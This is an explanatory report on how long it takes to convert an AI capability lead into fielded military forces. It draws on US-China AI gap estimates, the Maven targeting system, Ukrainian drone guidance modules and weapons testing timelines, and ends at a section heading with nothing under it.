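# How long it takes to turn an AI lead into fielded military forces

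## What must happen before an AI lead becomes a stronger armed force?

An AI lead is how far ahead, in months or years, one country's or company's best AI systems are of a rival's. The fielding lag is the time between having a superior AI capability and having enough usable forces based on it to matter. The two need to be considered together because AI may soon design better weapons than human engineers and plan better campaigns than human staffs, but weapons are still physical objects that somebody has to test, build in quantity and hand to trained people.

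Large weapons programmes often run for a decade or more, while estimates of the American lead over China in AI range from a few weeks to about eight months. Some expect AI to shorten the time needed to develop and field weapons, first in the laboratory and later in the factory. Others expect explosives plants, test ranges and military habits to delay fielding until any lead has run out.

### From design to repair

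To develop a new anti-ship missile, engineers first settle the design of the airframe, the motor, the seeker that finds the target and the steering software. They then make a prototype, usually a handful of missiles built largely by hand, with little regard for whether a production line could make them. The missile then goes through test and evaluation, a series of trials to show whether it works, is safe and suits its users. Early trials check it against its specification, and if it fails, it goes back to the designers. In later trials, ordinary crews use it in bad weather and under jamming.

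The missile also needs a factory, either a greenfield plant (built on a new site) or a retrofit (an existing factory converted to a new product). Both need tooling, such as moulds, jigs and test rigs, which often fits only one product. Materials and parts come from other firms, which have their own backlogs. Most missiles need a solid rocket motor (a casing filled with solid propellant), and all of them need energetics (the explosives and propellants in the motor and warhead). A shortage of motors or energetics stops production. Mass production starts slowly and speeds up as workers find and fix faults in the process.

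After delivery, crews train and commanders revise their doctrine, the agreed way of fighting that a force teaches and organises itself around. A missile that outranges its predecessor is of little use to a fleet that still sails and scouts as it did before. Supply and repair come last and continue for as long as the weapon is in service. Without spare parts and technicians, the number of working missiles starts to fall soon after the first delivery.

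Several of these steps can overlap. A government can build the factory and order parts that take a long time to arrive while testing continues, if it accepts the risk that a failed test will change the design and make the new tooling useless. Before the weapon arrives, crews can train on simulators and staffs can try out doctrine in war games. Other steps must happen in order. Engineers must build a prototype before they can test it, and a factory must produce munitions before forces can stockpile them. Hardware goes through all of these steps, while software skips the factory but still needs testing and training.

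### The first unit and the useful quantity

People who quote a time to field a weapon often mean the time to one of two milestones. The earlier is initial operational capability, when a first unit can use the new system in combat. The later comes when the force has enough of these systems to change the course of a war.

A navy can arm its first ship with a new missile years before it has all the missiles it wants. In a hypothetical case, the navy wants 2,000 and the plant makes 40 a month. The first ship's 20 missiles take two weeks to produce, while the full 2,000 take 50 months, or longer if production starts slowly. If war breaks out in the meantime and the fleet fires 30 a month, the stock grows by only 10 a month.

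Kyle Dotterrer, an Army captain writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, describes a US defence department directive to integrate commercial AI models within thirty days of their public release. Thirty days is a plausible time for getting a model onto a military network, but it is no guide to when thousands of units will plan, shoot and resupply differently because of the model.

### The critical path

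The critical path is the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, and it sets the shortest possible total time. In another invented schedule, design takes 24 months, testing 36, building the factory 24 and training 18. If the steps run one after another, the programme takes 102 months, or eight and a half years.

If AI makes the design work ten times faster, design falls from 24 months to 2.4 and the whole programme falls from 102 months to 80.4, which makes it about 1.27 times as fast. Even instant design would leave 78 months. In general, if a step takes a share *s* of the total and becomes *k* times faster, the new total is the old one multiplied by (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*). However large *k* is, the saving cannot exceed a share *s* of the original total. Computer engineers call this rule Amdahl's law.

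Overlapping the steps saves more time in this case. If builders put up the factory during the 36 months of testing, the 24 months of construction add nothing to the total.

| Invented schedule | Total in months |
|---|---|
| Everything in sequence | 102 |
| Design ten times faster | 80.4 |
| Factory built during testing, design at the old speed | 78 |
| Both changes | 56.4 |
| Both changes, and testing time halved | 44.4 |

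Speeding up one step shortens the programme only until a parallel step takes longer. In the last row, halving the tests takes 18 months off them but only 12 off the programme, because the factory takes 24 months and the programme must now wait for it.

The arithmetic treats the steps as independent, which is not quite true. A human or AI designer can shorten the factory and supply steps by choosing a weapon that is easy to make, with commercial parts and an ordinary engine. AI may also speed up testing or factory building directly. To collapse the fielding lag, AI would therefore have to shorten nearly every long step, not just design.

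### How large the lead is now

Most published estimates measure the AI lead as the months between a Chinese model's release and that of the earlier American model it roughly equals. A careful recent example is *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. CAISI found its overall ability similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, a gap of about six months. In cyber operations it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a gap of about four months. Earlier in 2026, CAISI had estimated that another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4, was about eight months behind, based on nine benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) in five fields.

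CAISI combines such different tests using item response theory, a method that estimates each model's ability and each problem's difficulty together from the pattern of successes and failures. On CAISI's scale, a model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task.

The measured size of an AI lead depends heavily on the choice of tests. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%. On PortBench, a private set of programming tasks written by CAISI, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, Opus 4.8 scored 60.7% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Tests on which models score near the maximum hide differences that harder, unseen tests reveal. Percentage gaps, such as the 2.7% that Caixin Global (2026) reports from Stanford University's AI Index or the roughly 3% in China Daily's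 *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), therefore call for caution, because a 3% gap in score can correspond to a lead of half a year.

Other estimates of the gap in months are close to CAISI's. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Its data end around the start of 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute, according to The Decoder, put open models four to seven months behind the leaders, compared with six to ten months at the start of 2025. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, roughly matched the leading closed models of six to seven months earlier, though only in cybersecurity.

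The main dissent from the assumption that the US leads by six to 12 months dates from July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that the model ranked above Opus 4.8 in Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, and suggested that the lead might have collapsed. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute drew the same conclusion in a report that the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce used as the basis for *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

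Part of this disagreement comes from how the gap is measured. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 points out that models arrive in jumps, so a Chinese model usually falls between two American ones in capability. Matching it to the better one understates the gap, and matching it to the weaker one overstates it. Kimi K3 fell between Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, so matching it to Fable 5, which had come out only in June, gives a gap of about a month. Scaling01 prefers to compare smooth trend lines fitted to each country's models. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 also did much worse on cyber tests than on general rankings, which is evidence against it having caught up in every area.

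Since then the gap has probably stopped shrinking. Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on Epoch's index in November, compared with 169 for the October leaders (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Z.ai's next flagship is behind schedule, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), who blame American chip rules and new defences against distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

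About six months is a reasonable estimate of the lead at the end of 2026, but it covers only released models. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China also runs models it has not made public, so the true gap could be smaller or larger.

### When the lead is shorter than the lag

A six-month lead is far shorter than even the fastest invented schedule above, which takes 44.4 months. The Cipher Brief calls a lead of this size "effectively meaningless from a military standpoint", arguing that armed forces need years to absorb AI. The article doesn't measure how many years, and its examples mostly concern software and its integration into command systems. Dotterrer starts from the same premise, that rivals copy AI ideas within months, and concludes that the advantage will go to whoever moves fastest from concept to fielded capability.

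A six-month AI lead can still produce a brief military head start, so "meaningless" is a little too strong. Suppose two rivals both need 56.4 months to field the missile, and one reaches the necessary AI six months earlier. It will also have its first missiles six months earlier. By then the other side will have had equally good AI for more than four years. At 40 missiles a month, the leader will have made 240 of the 2,000 it wanted before the rival's deliveries start. A rival that builds faster, or finds a counter to the missile during those four years, can erase even this advantage. An AI lead that widens in the meantime would increase it.

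Dotterrer contrasts AI, which can be copied with equipment that is openly sold, with nuclear weapons. He notes that the physics of fission has been in textbooks for generations, yet only nine countries have built a bomb, because the materials are scarce and controllable. An AI-designed missile complicates his case because its design may leak in weeks, but whoever obtains it still needs a factory, propellant and crews.

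### Research at ten times the speed

The lag can also hurt the country that already has the stronger forces. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026), a paper OpenAI published in February, gives a thought experiment about submarines. The US Navy plans twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles, and their value as a deterrent depends on enemies being unable to find them. Suppose that by 2030 AI makes the science of undersea sensing advance ten times faster. By 2040, the field would have made a century's worth of progress, reaching the level otherwise expected in about 2130. The last of the twelve submarines would not yet have made its first deployment, but the science of finding it would already be fifty years beyond the level otherwise expected at the end of its planned life.

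The tenfold rate is an assumption. Pruet and colleagues write that nobody can yet make sound projections of AI's effect on science. They cite both Microsoft's goal of fitting 250 years of chemistry and materials research into 25 and a warning from the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan that AI might even slow science down. They do sketch one route from AI research to a military capability. Superconducting sensors are extremely sensitive to the magnetic disturbance that a metal hull makes, and a superconductor that worked at higher temperatures would make them practical at sea. AI shows some promise in the search for such a material, but no breakthrough had been confirmed when they wrote.

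Even with a century of advances in sensing science, somebody would still have to manufacture the instruments, spread them across an ocean, connect them and learn to read them. Pruet and colleagues do not estimate how long that would take. Their example is best read as a comparison of two fielding times, since a submarine class takes decades and a detection system might take far less. The slower programme bears the greater risk because its designers had to commit themselves before the science advanced.

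The paper also draws on interviews with senior national security figures, several of whom doubted that technology would set the pace. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told the team that AI's military impact was "not predominantly dependent on the technology, but on the assimilation process". Pruet and colleagues observe that much of the dispute over when far more capable AI will arrive is now between two years and ten, and both are short compared with the time security institutions take to change.

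Governments' beliefs about how long it takes to turn an AI lead into fielded forces may affect the risk of war years before any new weapon reaches a unit. A country that believes it has time to answer a rival's advance has less reason to strike first. The country behind gains little from attacking if AI brings its benefits gradually, but if a small lead could quickly become decisive, waiting looks dangerous and it is more tempted to cripple the leader's AI programme.

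## Which military gains from AI need no new factories?

Better software can strengthen an armed force within weeks or months if the force already has the sensors, aircraft and munitions that the software works with. The two best-documented cases are an American targeting system and the guidance modules on Ukrainian drones. In both, the first working version took years, but later improvements came much faster.

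### Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, at first to search drone video that analysts had no time to watch. Its main product, the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, puts drone video, satellite images, radar data and intelligence reports on one map. Computer vision models, which recognise objects in images, draw boxes around possible targets. After an analyst checks a target, the software ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could strike it, taking account of distance, fuel and time. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to the next by hand. His remark appears in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and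 International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

An anonymous intelligence official told the journalist Katrina Manson, for a book on Maven, that computer vision had raised the number of targets the military could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's language model Claude had raised it to 5,000. These are the best-known figures for Maven's speed, and *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, repeats them. Claude looks for patterns across thousands of detections, answers analysts' questions in plain English and suggests courses of action. Maven also reduces the number of staff needed. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched the performance of an Iraq war cell that had more than 2,000, though exercises are easier than war.

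The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, was a much larger test. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day, according to a White House count in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Al-Monitor (2026) cites a CSIS estimate that the pace settled at 300 to 500 a day after three weeks. The figure of 5,000 therefore describes how many targets the staff could process in a day, about fifteen times the average number struck. The pace was probably limited by aircraft, munitions and the supply of targets worth hitting rather than by how fast staff could choose targets.

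Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, judges that the faster strikes brought no strategic success and did not change how America fights. He compares counting targets to counting sorties and bombs in Vietnam, which was a notoriously poor measure of progress. His judgement is little evidence of whether Maven works as designed, because a targeting system can't make up for a poor strategy. But it does mean that a fifty-fold rise in targets processed doesn't measure the gain in military power.

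Speed doesn't guarantee accuracy either. The strikes on the first day killed more than 170 people at a school in Minab, reportedly because the intelligence was out of date. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm rose during the early use of Maven in Somalia. The timing alone does not prove that Maven caused the rise, but the study found no evidence for its advocates' claim that it reduces harm.

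Maven had been in development for almost nine years when the Iran war began. The language model was added much faster. Palantir announced in November 2024, fifteen months before the war, that it would bring Claude to classified networks. Maven grew from about 20,000 users in May 2025 to more than 100,000 by September 2026, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

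Even so, the military cannot swap in a better model quickly. In 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, which refused to drop its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said he could not simply switch on other companies' models, because connecting them to classified systems takes a lot of work. A country can therefore lead in AI while its armed forces lack access to the leading model.

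### Guidance modules on cheap drones

Most of the small attack drones that Ukraine and Russia use are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through the drone's camera and usually crashes into the target. Drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, put the share at 95% in September 2026 (Thomas 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*).

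Most FPV drone attacks fail, often in the last few hundred metres. Portable jammers cut the radio link within 200 to 300 metres of a valuable target, and hills and buildings block the signal as the drone descends. The video can also reach the pilot two or three seconds late, which makes a moving vehicle hard to hit.

A guidance module is a computer, usually smaller than a bar of soap and often with its own camera, that takes over a drone's final approach. The pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target on the video feed and flips a switch to lock on, typically from 500 to 1,000 metres away. One algorithm then tracks the target while another flies the drone towards it, so the attack continues even if the radio link fails. Some modules also have a cruise mode that holds height, speed and direction while the drone crosses a jammed area.

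CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025, reports that such guidance raises the share of drones reaching their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. Several interviewees from different military units and companies agreed on those figures, but the figures are estimates from practice, not trial results. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law claims a smaller gain, saying its own module multiplies the success rate by two to four. Highly skilled pilots already succeed 30–50% of the time without a module, so they gain less than beginners. A drone that reaches its target may still not destroy it, for example if it hits a tank somewhere other than its weakest point.

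Fourth Law's guidance module costs $50 to $100, according to CSIS. A complete drone with the module sold for about $448 in September 2025, according to DroneXL (2026). Steckler lists the module at $300, but the article he links to, in the newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor, gives that price for a different product, which spots incoming Shahed attack drones for interceptor pilots.

Guidance modules can replace a great deal of drone production. If 15% of 10,000 unguided drones reach their targets, that is 1,500 hits. If modules raise the rate to 75%, the same number of drones makes 7,500 hits, and a force without modules would need 50,000 drones to match that. Even if modules only double the success rate, the lowest gain their maker claims, they are worth another 10,000 drones. Somebody still has to make the modules, but they use cheap computer boards of a kind that electronics firms already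 produce in bulk.

The pilot still has to launch the drone, fly it to the area, find a target and decide to attack. A programmer in Ukraine's National Guard calls this "task-level autonomy" in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. A typical strike takes three to six people, including an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who approves the attack. CSIS writes that nobody has fielded a drone that does the whole job alone, and that Russia has come closest with its V2U. The Fourth Law expects AI to lighten operators' work over the next two to three years without replacing them. The largest saving so far is in training, because soldiers can learn to use the automatic functions in a day or less.

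### How fast designs change

How long a revision takes depends largely on how much hardware it involves and whether a working version already exists. The times below come from makers' statements and interviews, except the one for the Russian drone, which comes from the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. The figure for The Fourth Law's first module comes from Scroll.media's *Vyriy and The Fourth Law Launch Mass Production of Autonomous Drones*.

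| Change | Time taken | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Acoustic sensors learn to recognise a new type of drone | About a week, then a remote update | CSIS |
| Makers fit an existing guidance kit, ZIR, to another drone model | Several weeks to a month | CSIS |
| The Fourth Law and TAF Industries combine a module and an airframe into a certified drone | Spring to July 2026 | DroneXL |
| Russia's Tyuvik homing drone goes from first tests to serial production | June 2024 to May 2025 | Institute for the Study of War |
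| The Fourth Law takes its first guidance module to mass production | Nearly two years, to September 2025 | Scroll.media |
| The American firm Skydio develops a drone that resists Russian jamming | 2022 to 2024 | CSIS |

Skydio's earlier drone used fixed radio frequencies, as the US military had specified in the early 2010s, and Russian jammers defeated it in 2022. Skydio's staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times while developing the replacement. The acoustic sensors needed only recordings of the new drone and a software update, with no new parts.

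Much of the speed comes from close contact between makers and users. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026), a US Army War College article, reports that developers in Ukraine work near the units that use their software and send out updates under fire. Ukraine's government programme Brave1 moves commercial technology into combat within weeks. The Russian maker of the Lancet attack drone also responds within weeks when operators report that its range is too short or its warhead too weak. Ruzic doubts that a peacetime force could copy the Ukrainian system, because people accept such loose rules and personal risks only when their country's survival is at stake. Peacetime forces also have habits and career incentives that discourage them from adopting new weapons.

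A quick revision can still take a long time to spread. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-guided drones, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. CSIS researcher Kateryna Bondar estimated that the military wanted at least half of its 2025 purchases to have AI guidance (Breaking Defense, 2025). By July 2026, Ukrainian factories were making tens of thousands of drones a month with The Fourth Law's modules. Janes reported that two other companies, Skyfall and Auterion, began delivering 50,000 German-funded Shrike drones with a similar system that month. Getting from the first sizeable order to production on this scale took about two years, even for a part that costs less than $100.

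A six-month AI lead is long enough to matter for software revisions. A force that updates its software every month could make six rounds of improvements before its rival had equally good AI. The rival would get some of those improvements sooner, because each side captures the other's drones. CSIS reports that an enemy can copy hardware within weeks, but encryption makes the onboard software much harder to copy.

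Cyber capability has an even shorter lag, because it comes with the model. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that the newest models could take over its hardest simulated company network without human help, though nobody was actively defending it.

### What software cannot supply

Small drones cannot run the most capable AI models. Steckler reports that the best object detection models for small onboard computers perform about 30% worse than the laboratory versions, and that models able to reason about a scene are far too slow for combat. A more powerful computer needs a bigger battery and a bigger, more expensive drone. Ukrainian developers therefore train small models on small datasets and use freely available vision software, which their enemies can use too. A country with the best large models gains little from them on the drone itself. It is more likely to benefit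 when engineers use those models to write and test the onboard software faster.

Maven runs on large computers, so it can use the leading models directly, but it needs a lot of computing power. At one point in the Iran war, users consumed about 20 billion tokens (the fragments of text that a language model processes) in a day. In Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, Stanley says his biggest fear is that the Pentagon may not be able to keep up with demand.

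Guidance modules solve only part of the jamming problem, because the pilot still needs a working link to find the target. Many drones in Ukraine now avoid jamming without any AI, by trailing a fibre-optic cable instead of using radio. A drone can navigate without GPS by comparing the ground below with stored satellite images, but this works best at high altitude and poorly in smoke, dust or bad light. Drones in a swarm need radio links to coordinate with one another, and an enemy can jam those too. The Fourth Law, a company that hopes to build swarms, says that people often overstate what swarms can do today.

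Battlefield data is scarce, and it goes out of date. The driverless car company Waymo has more than 500,000 hours of driving data from the places where its cars operate, and no army has anything similar for a future battlefield. Enemies also try to fool the models. US Marines once got past an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. In 2022 a Ukrainian team trained models on footage from roadside cameras to track Russian columns. Those models became much less useful when the Russians retreated from the north and the front settled, and the team had to start again with drone video.

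Ukraine now lets partner companies train their models on its war data, Fedorov said in May 2026 (The Insider, *General AI*, 2026). A country with better AI but no recent war may well start with worse drone software than Ukraine's.

Faster targeting also uses up munitions faster. A hypothetical force with 10,000 guided weapons, using one per target, would run out in 100 days at 100 targets a day, in 29 days at the Iran war's average of 340, and in two days at 5,000. The Iran war drew on American missile stocks that take years to rebuild. AI guidance on drones has the opposite effect because, according to CSIS, it cuts the number needed per target from eight or nine to one or two.

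Better software can also increase demand for the aircraft that carries it. The American company Shield AI sent a few of its V-BAT reconnaissance drones to Ukraine in the summer of 2024. Later that year, a V-BAT with software that works out the aircraft's position without GPS flew 95 kilometres into contested territory and found a Russian air defence battery for a rocket strike. Ukraine then ordered more than 200, but Shield AI could build only 120 a year at the time.

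## How long do designing and testing a weapon take, and how much could AI save?

Major American weapons take about eleven years on average to equip their first combat-ready unit, while many software updates take weeks or months. The *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, covers 75 major programmes. The 43 that had reached this stage, called initial operational capability, took 132 months on average from the start of the programme. Another 17 that had not yet reached it were expected to take 149 months.

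These averages leave out some of the worst cases. They exclude the other 15 programmes, which had either a classified date or none, and programmes that end before delivering anything. The Pentagon spent more than 13 years and $7 billion on a new ground control system for GPS satellites before the Air Force's acquisition chief recommended cancelling it. Reforms have not shortened the wait so far. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) puts the average expected time at 10 years in 2019, just before the Pentagon rewrote its acquisition rules to favour speed, and at about 12 years in 2025.

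The Pentagon also has a faster route, the "middle tier of acquisition", which is supposed to take no more than five years. GAO found that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technologies, and many could not make them work in time. The F-15EX, a new version of a fighter that first flew in the 1970s, started with mature technology and reached full-rate production within five years. AI-designed weapons may therefore face a trade-off between originality and speed, because a more original design has more unproven parts to test.

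### Why testing takes years

The Pentagon calls the early trials developmental tests and the later, more realistic ones operational tests. It also runs live-fire tests, which show how well a weapon destroys a target or survives a hit. Operational tests traditionally use weapons from the first small production batches, so a factory must be running before the last tests can finish.

Preparing for a missile test can take months, even though the flight lasts only minutes. The US Army's Precision Strike Missile (PrSM) can fly more than 400 kilometres, so a full-range shot needs a corridor at least that long, clear of aircraft, ships and people and covered by radars and cameras. Few test ranges are that large, and programmes have to share them, so a team can lose its slot if a storm hits or a radar breaks. Engineers then study the data from the shot before they risk another missile. If the shot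 failed, they must find the cause, change the design, build new hardware and test again.

Missiles are also expensive, so programmes test-fire very few of them. PrSM entered production in July 2025 after 11 flight tests. Even if all 11 had succeeded, they alone would establish with 95% confidence only that the missile works at least 76% of the time. For *n* straight successes, the minimum reliability *r* established at that confidence level is given by *r*ⁿ = 0.05. It takes 29 straight successes to establish 90% reliability and 299 to establish 99%. Engineers know more than the flight tests alone can show, because they also have results from ground tests and simulations.

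GAO thinks the delays that programme managers often blame on testing usually start earlier, with unrealistic schedules and optimistic assumptions about how the trials will go. The trials then expose faults in the design. Failures in the first phase of PrSM's operational testing delayed the decision on full-rate production by six months. Problems in operational testing, along with other factors, delayed the StormBreaker glide bomb by more than five years. If AI helped engineers avoid such failures, it would save test time even if each trial took as long as before.

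Even after successful tests, a weapon can still take years to enter service. The Air Force's new nuclear cruise missile, the Long Range Standoff weapon, completed seven ground tests and six flight tests in 2025. Its managers say it is on schedule, with a decision to start production in 2027 and the first missiles in service in 2030.

The cost of testing is a poor guide to how long it takes, because a programme that is waiting for a test range or a spare part can lose months while spending relatively little. Steckler cites estimates from the research institute RAND that test and evaluation accounts for 21% of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15% for guided weapons, but its share of the schedule could differ from these figures.

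### From first flight to service

The US Navy's MQ-8C Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter for reconnaissance and targeting, shows how different the two shares can be. After an urgent request in 2011, Northrop Grumman won a $262 million contract in 2012 and flew the aircraft a year later. The Navy cleared it for operations in 2019, after six more years of development, operational tests and safety assessments, and decided in 2024 to get rid of it.

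THAAD, a system that shoots down ballistic missiles, took longer still. The contract dates from 1992 and testing began in 1995, but years of failed tests followed. The manufacturer, Lockheed, told Congress that rushed development and poor quality control were to blame. The first THAAD system entered service in 2008. The rush delayed the program by far more time than it may have saved before the first test.

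Some programmes save time by putting weapons into service before testing ends. The Army began fielding early PrSM missiles in September 2023, almost two years before the programme formally entered production. By mid-2026, the Army had received nearly 100 and had used the missile in the war with Iran. GAO warns that overlapping testing and fielding raises the risk of delays and extra costs, but that risk may be worth taking for a country trying to use a short AI lead.

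### The T-7A and digital design

The T-7A Red Hawk, a training jet that Boeing developed with the Swedish company Saab, is a useful test of whether better design tools shorten whole programmes. Boeing used digital engineering, in which everyone, including the factory and suppliers, works from one detailed computer model of the aircraft instead of drawings. The US Air Force was so enthusiastic about this approach that in 2020 it briefly tried to rename the trainer the "eT-7", according to Defense News (2023).

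The T-7A took only 36 months to go from computer design to first flight, according to Boeing's *Computer screen to first flight in three years* (2020). The National Academies' *Digital Transformation in the Department of the Air Force* (2025) explains that working from a computer model also improved the design. Production and maintenance engineers could study the model as it developed, and they made the aircraft easier to assemble and repair. On earlier aircraft, they saw little of the design until Boeing had ordered the first parts, when changes were already expensive.

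The rest of the programme has been slow. The trainer first flew on 20 December 2016, and the Air Force awarded the contract in September 2018, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Air Force originally planned to have the trainer in service in 2024, but did not receive the first one at a training base until December 2025, according to The Aviationist (2026). It approved production on 23 April 2026. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force greenlights T-7A Red Hawk for production following Milestone C* gives 2027 as the goal for initial operational capability, but GAO reports that operational testing of the trainer's initial capabilities will run until April 2028. The Air Force will therefore either miss its goal or declare the aircraft ready before those tests end.

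The T-7A will therefore have taken at least ten years from first flight to service. The T-38, the trainer it replaces, took less than two, from April 1959 to March 1961, although its designers worked with drafting tables and slide rules. TWZ's *T-7A Delays Compound Pilot Shortage, Expose Digital Engineering Pitfalls* makes this comparison, which is a little unfair to the T-7A. The T-7A first flew as an entry in a competition, then waited 21 months for a contract. Boeing also bid only $9.2 billion for a programme the Air Force had expected to cost $19.2 billion. Richard Aboulafia, an aerospace analyst, argues that no amount of digital engineering can make up for an underpriced contract.

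Even so, some of the worst delays came from problems that Boeing's models had not prevented. The aircraft rocked from side to side when flying with its nose high, and the Air Force reported finding aerodynamic instability three times. In ejection tests, the seat slowed so sharply when the parachute opened that a pilot might have been concussed. Boeing told TWZ that surprises were still possible in flight tests at high nose angles, where airflow is hard to predict.

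AI might have helped with some of the later delays. GAO attributes them to extra engineering analysis, slow software development, and a shortage of flyable test aircraft caused by maintenance staffing problems and missing spare parts. AI could plausibly speed up the analysis and software development, but better engineering software would not supply missing parts. The Air Force also complained that Boeing took too long to correct faults, and AI might help with that too.

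Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, estimated in 2023 that digital engineering saves about 20% in time and money compared with the methods of a few years earlier. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that he called it "over-hyped" and thought that entirely new designs need at least as much physical testing as before. Cutting GAO's average of 132 months by 20% would save about 26 months, leaving a programme of almost nine years.

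AI may improve design much more than digital engineering did. The table below shows how much time that would save in three programmes, in whole years. The dates for the MQ-8C and THAAD come from Steckler. The T-7A count starts with Boeing's design work rather than the contract, and assumes the aircraft enters service in 2027.

| Programme | Start to first flight or test | First flight or test to service | Total | Total if the work before first flight or test is ten times faster | Total if the time after it halves |
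|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MQ-8C | 1 year | 6 years | 7 years | 6.1 years | 4 years |
| THAAD | 3 years | 13 years | 16 years | 13.3 years | 9.5 years |
| T-7A | 3 years | 10 years | 13 years | 10.3 years | 8 years |

Making the early work ten times faster saves between 13% and 21% of the total time. Halving the time after the first flight or test saves about 40%. Besides testing, that later period includes redesign, software work and waiting for decisions. AI could shorten some of these, so it may well save the most time after the prototype flies. Three programmes are too few to represent all weapons, and two of them are well known for their delays.

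### What simulation can replace

Simulation works best where engineers already have measurements to check it against. Once an aircraft has flown at several speeds and heights, a good model can predict how it will behave at those in between, so the programme can skip many flights. Engineers can run new guidance software through thousands of simulated attacks overnight. They can also check on a screen whether parts fit together and whether a mechanic can reach a pump. AI could speed up these methods by approximating slow physics calculations, and it could help engineers choose the most informative physical trials.

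A computer model is much less reliable beyond the conditions its makers have measured, as with the T-7A's instabilities. J.J. Gertler, an analyst at the Teal Group, told TWZ that digital engineering may help designers "get to a wrong answer faster", which they then have to undo. More computing power does not solve this if the model leaves out an important effect. To find out what is missing, somebody has to fly the aircraft, or at least test a scale model in a wind tunnel.

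Simulation is also poor at catching manufacturing faults, because a simulated missile normally matches its design exactly, while a real one may have a bad seal or a loose connector. Lockheed blamed THAAD's failures partly on poor quality control, which even a perfect simulation of the intended missile would not have caught. Enemy jammers and tactics are also hard to simulate, because they are partly secret and change in response to the weapon.

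The Pentagon has so far made little use of what simulation can do. Of 48 programmes that GAO reviewed, only four had tested or planned to test a complete digital prototype in a simulated operating environment. At least 30 of 41 had tested or planned to test a complete physical prototype in real conditions. The long average times therefore come mostly from programmes that never tried to replace many trials with simulation, and these averages may understate how much time AI could save. Satellite programmes already manage with fewer realistic trials because testing in orbit is difficult.

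### Testing weapons that contain AI

AI can also add testing work when it is part of the weapon. A conventional missile stays much the same after its tests, but developers update AI models every few months. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) argue in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that this makes it useless to test a model once and rely on the result for years. Software also needs security approval before it can run on a military network, and that approval can take 12 to 18 months. In a mid-2026 survey of Pentagon decision-makers, none reported an approval time under six months. At that pace, a six-month AI lead could run out before the model was approved for use.

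The Pentagon has responded by waiving some requirements and cutting its test office. Steckler puts the staff cut ordered in May 2025 at nearly 74%, while Kane and Chaudhry say it was roughly half. The office has since dropped almost 100 programmes from its oversight list. GAO found that the reductions limit how deeply and widely the office can oversee weapons testing.

Cutting reviews saves time, but any faults those reviews would have caught are still there when the weapon reaches its users. In 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three aircrew. The batteries worked largely automatically, and their operators had learned to trust them. Kane and Chaudhry point out that the Patriot was a mature system with a narrow task and had been tested for decades. In evaluations in 2024, the Maven targeting system identified objects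 correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Kane and Chaudhry know of no newer public figures, so it is unclear whether Maven has since caught up.

### Cheap weapons can be tested in use

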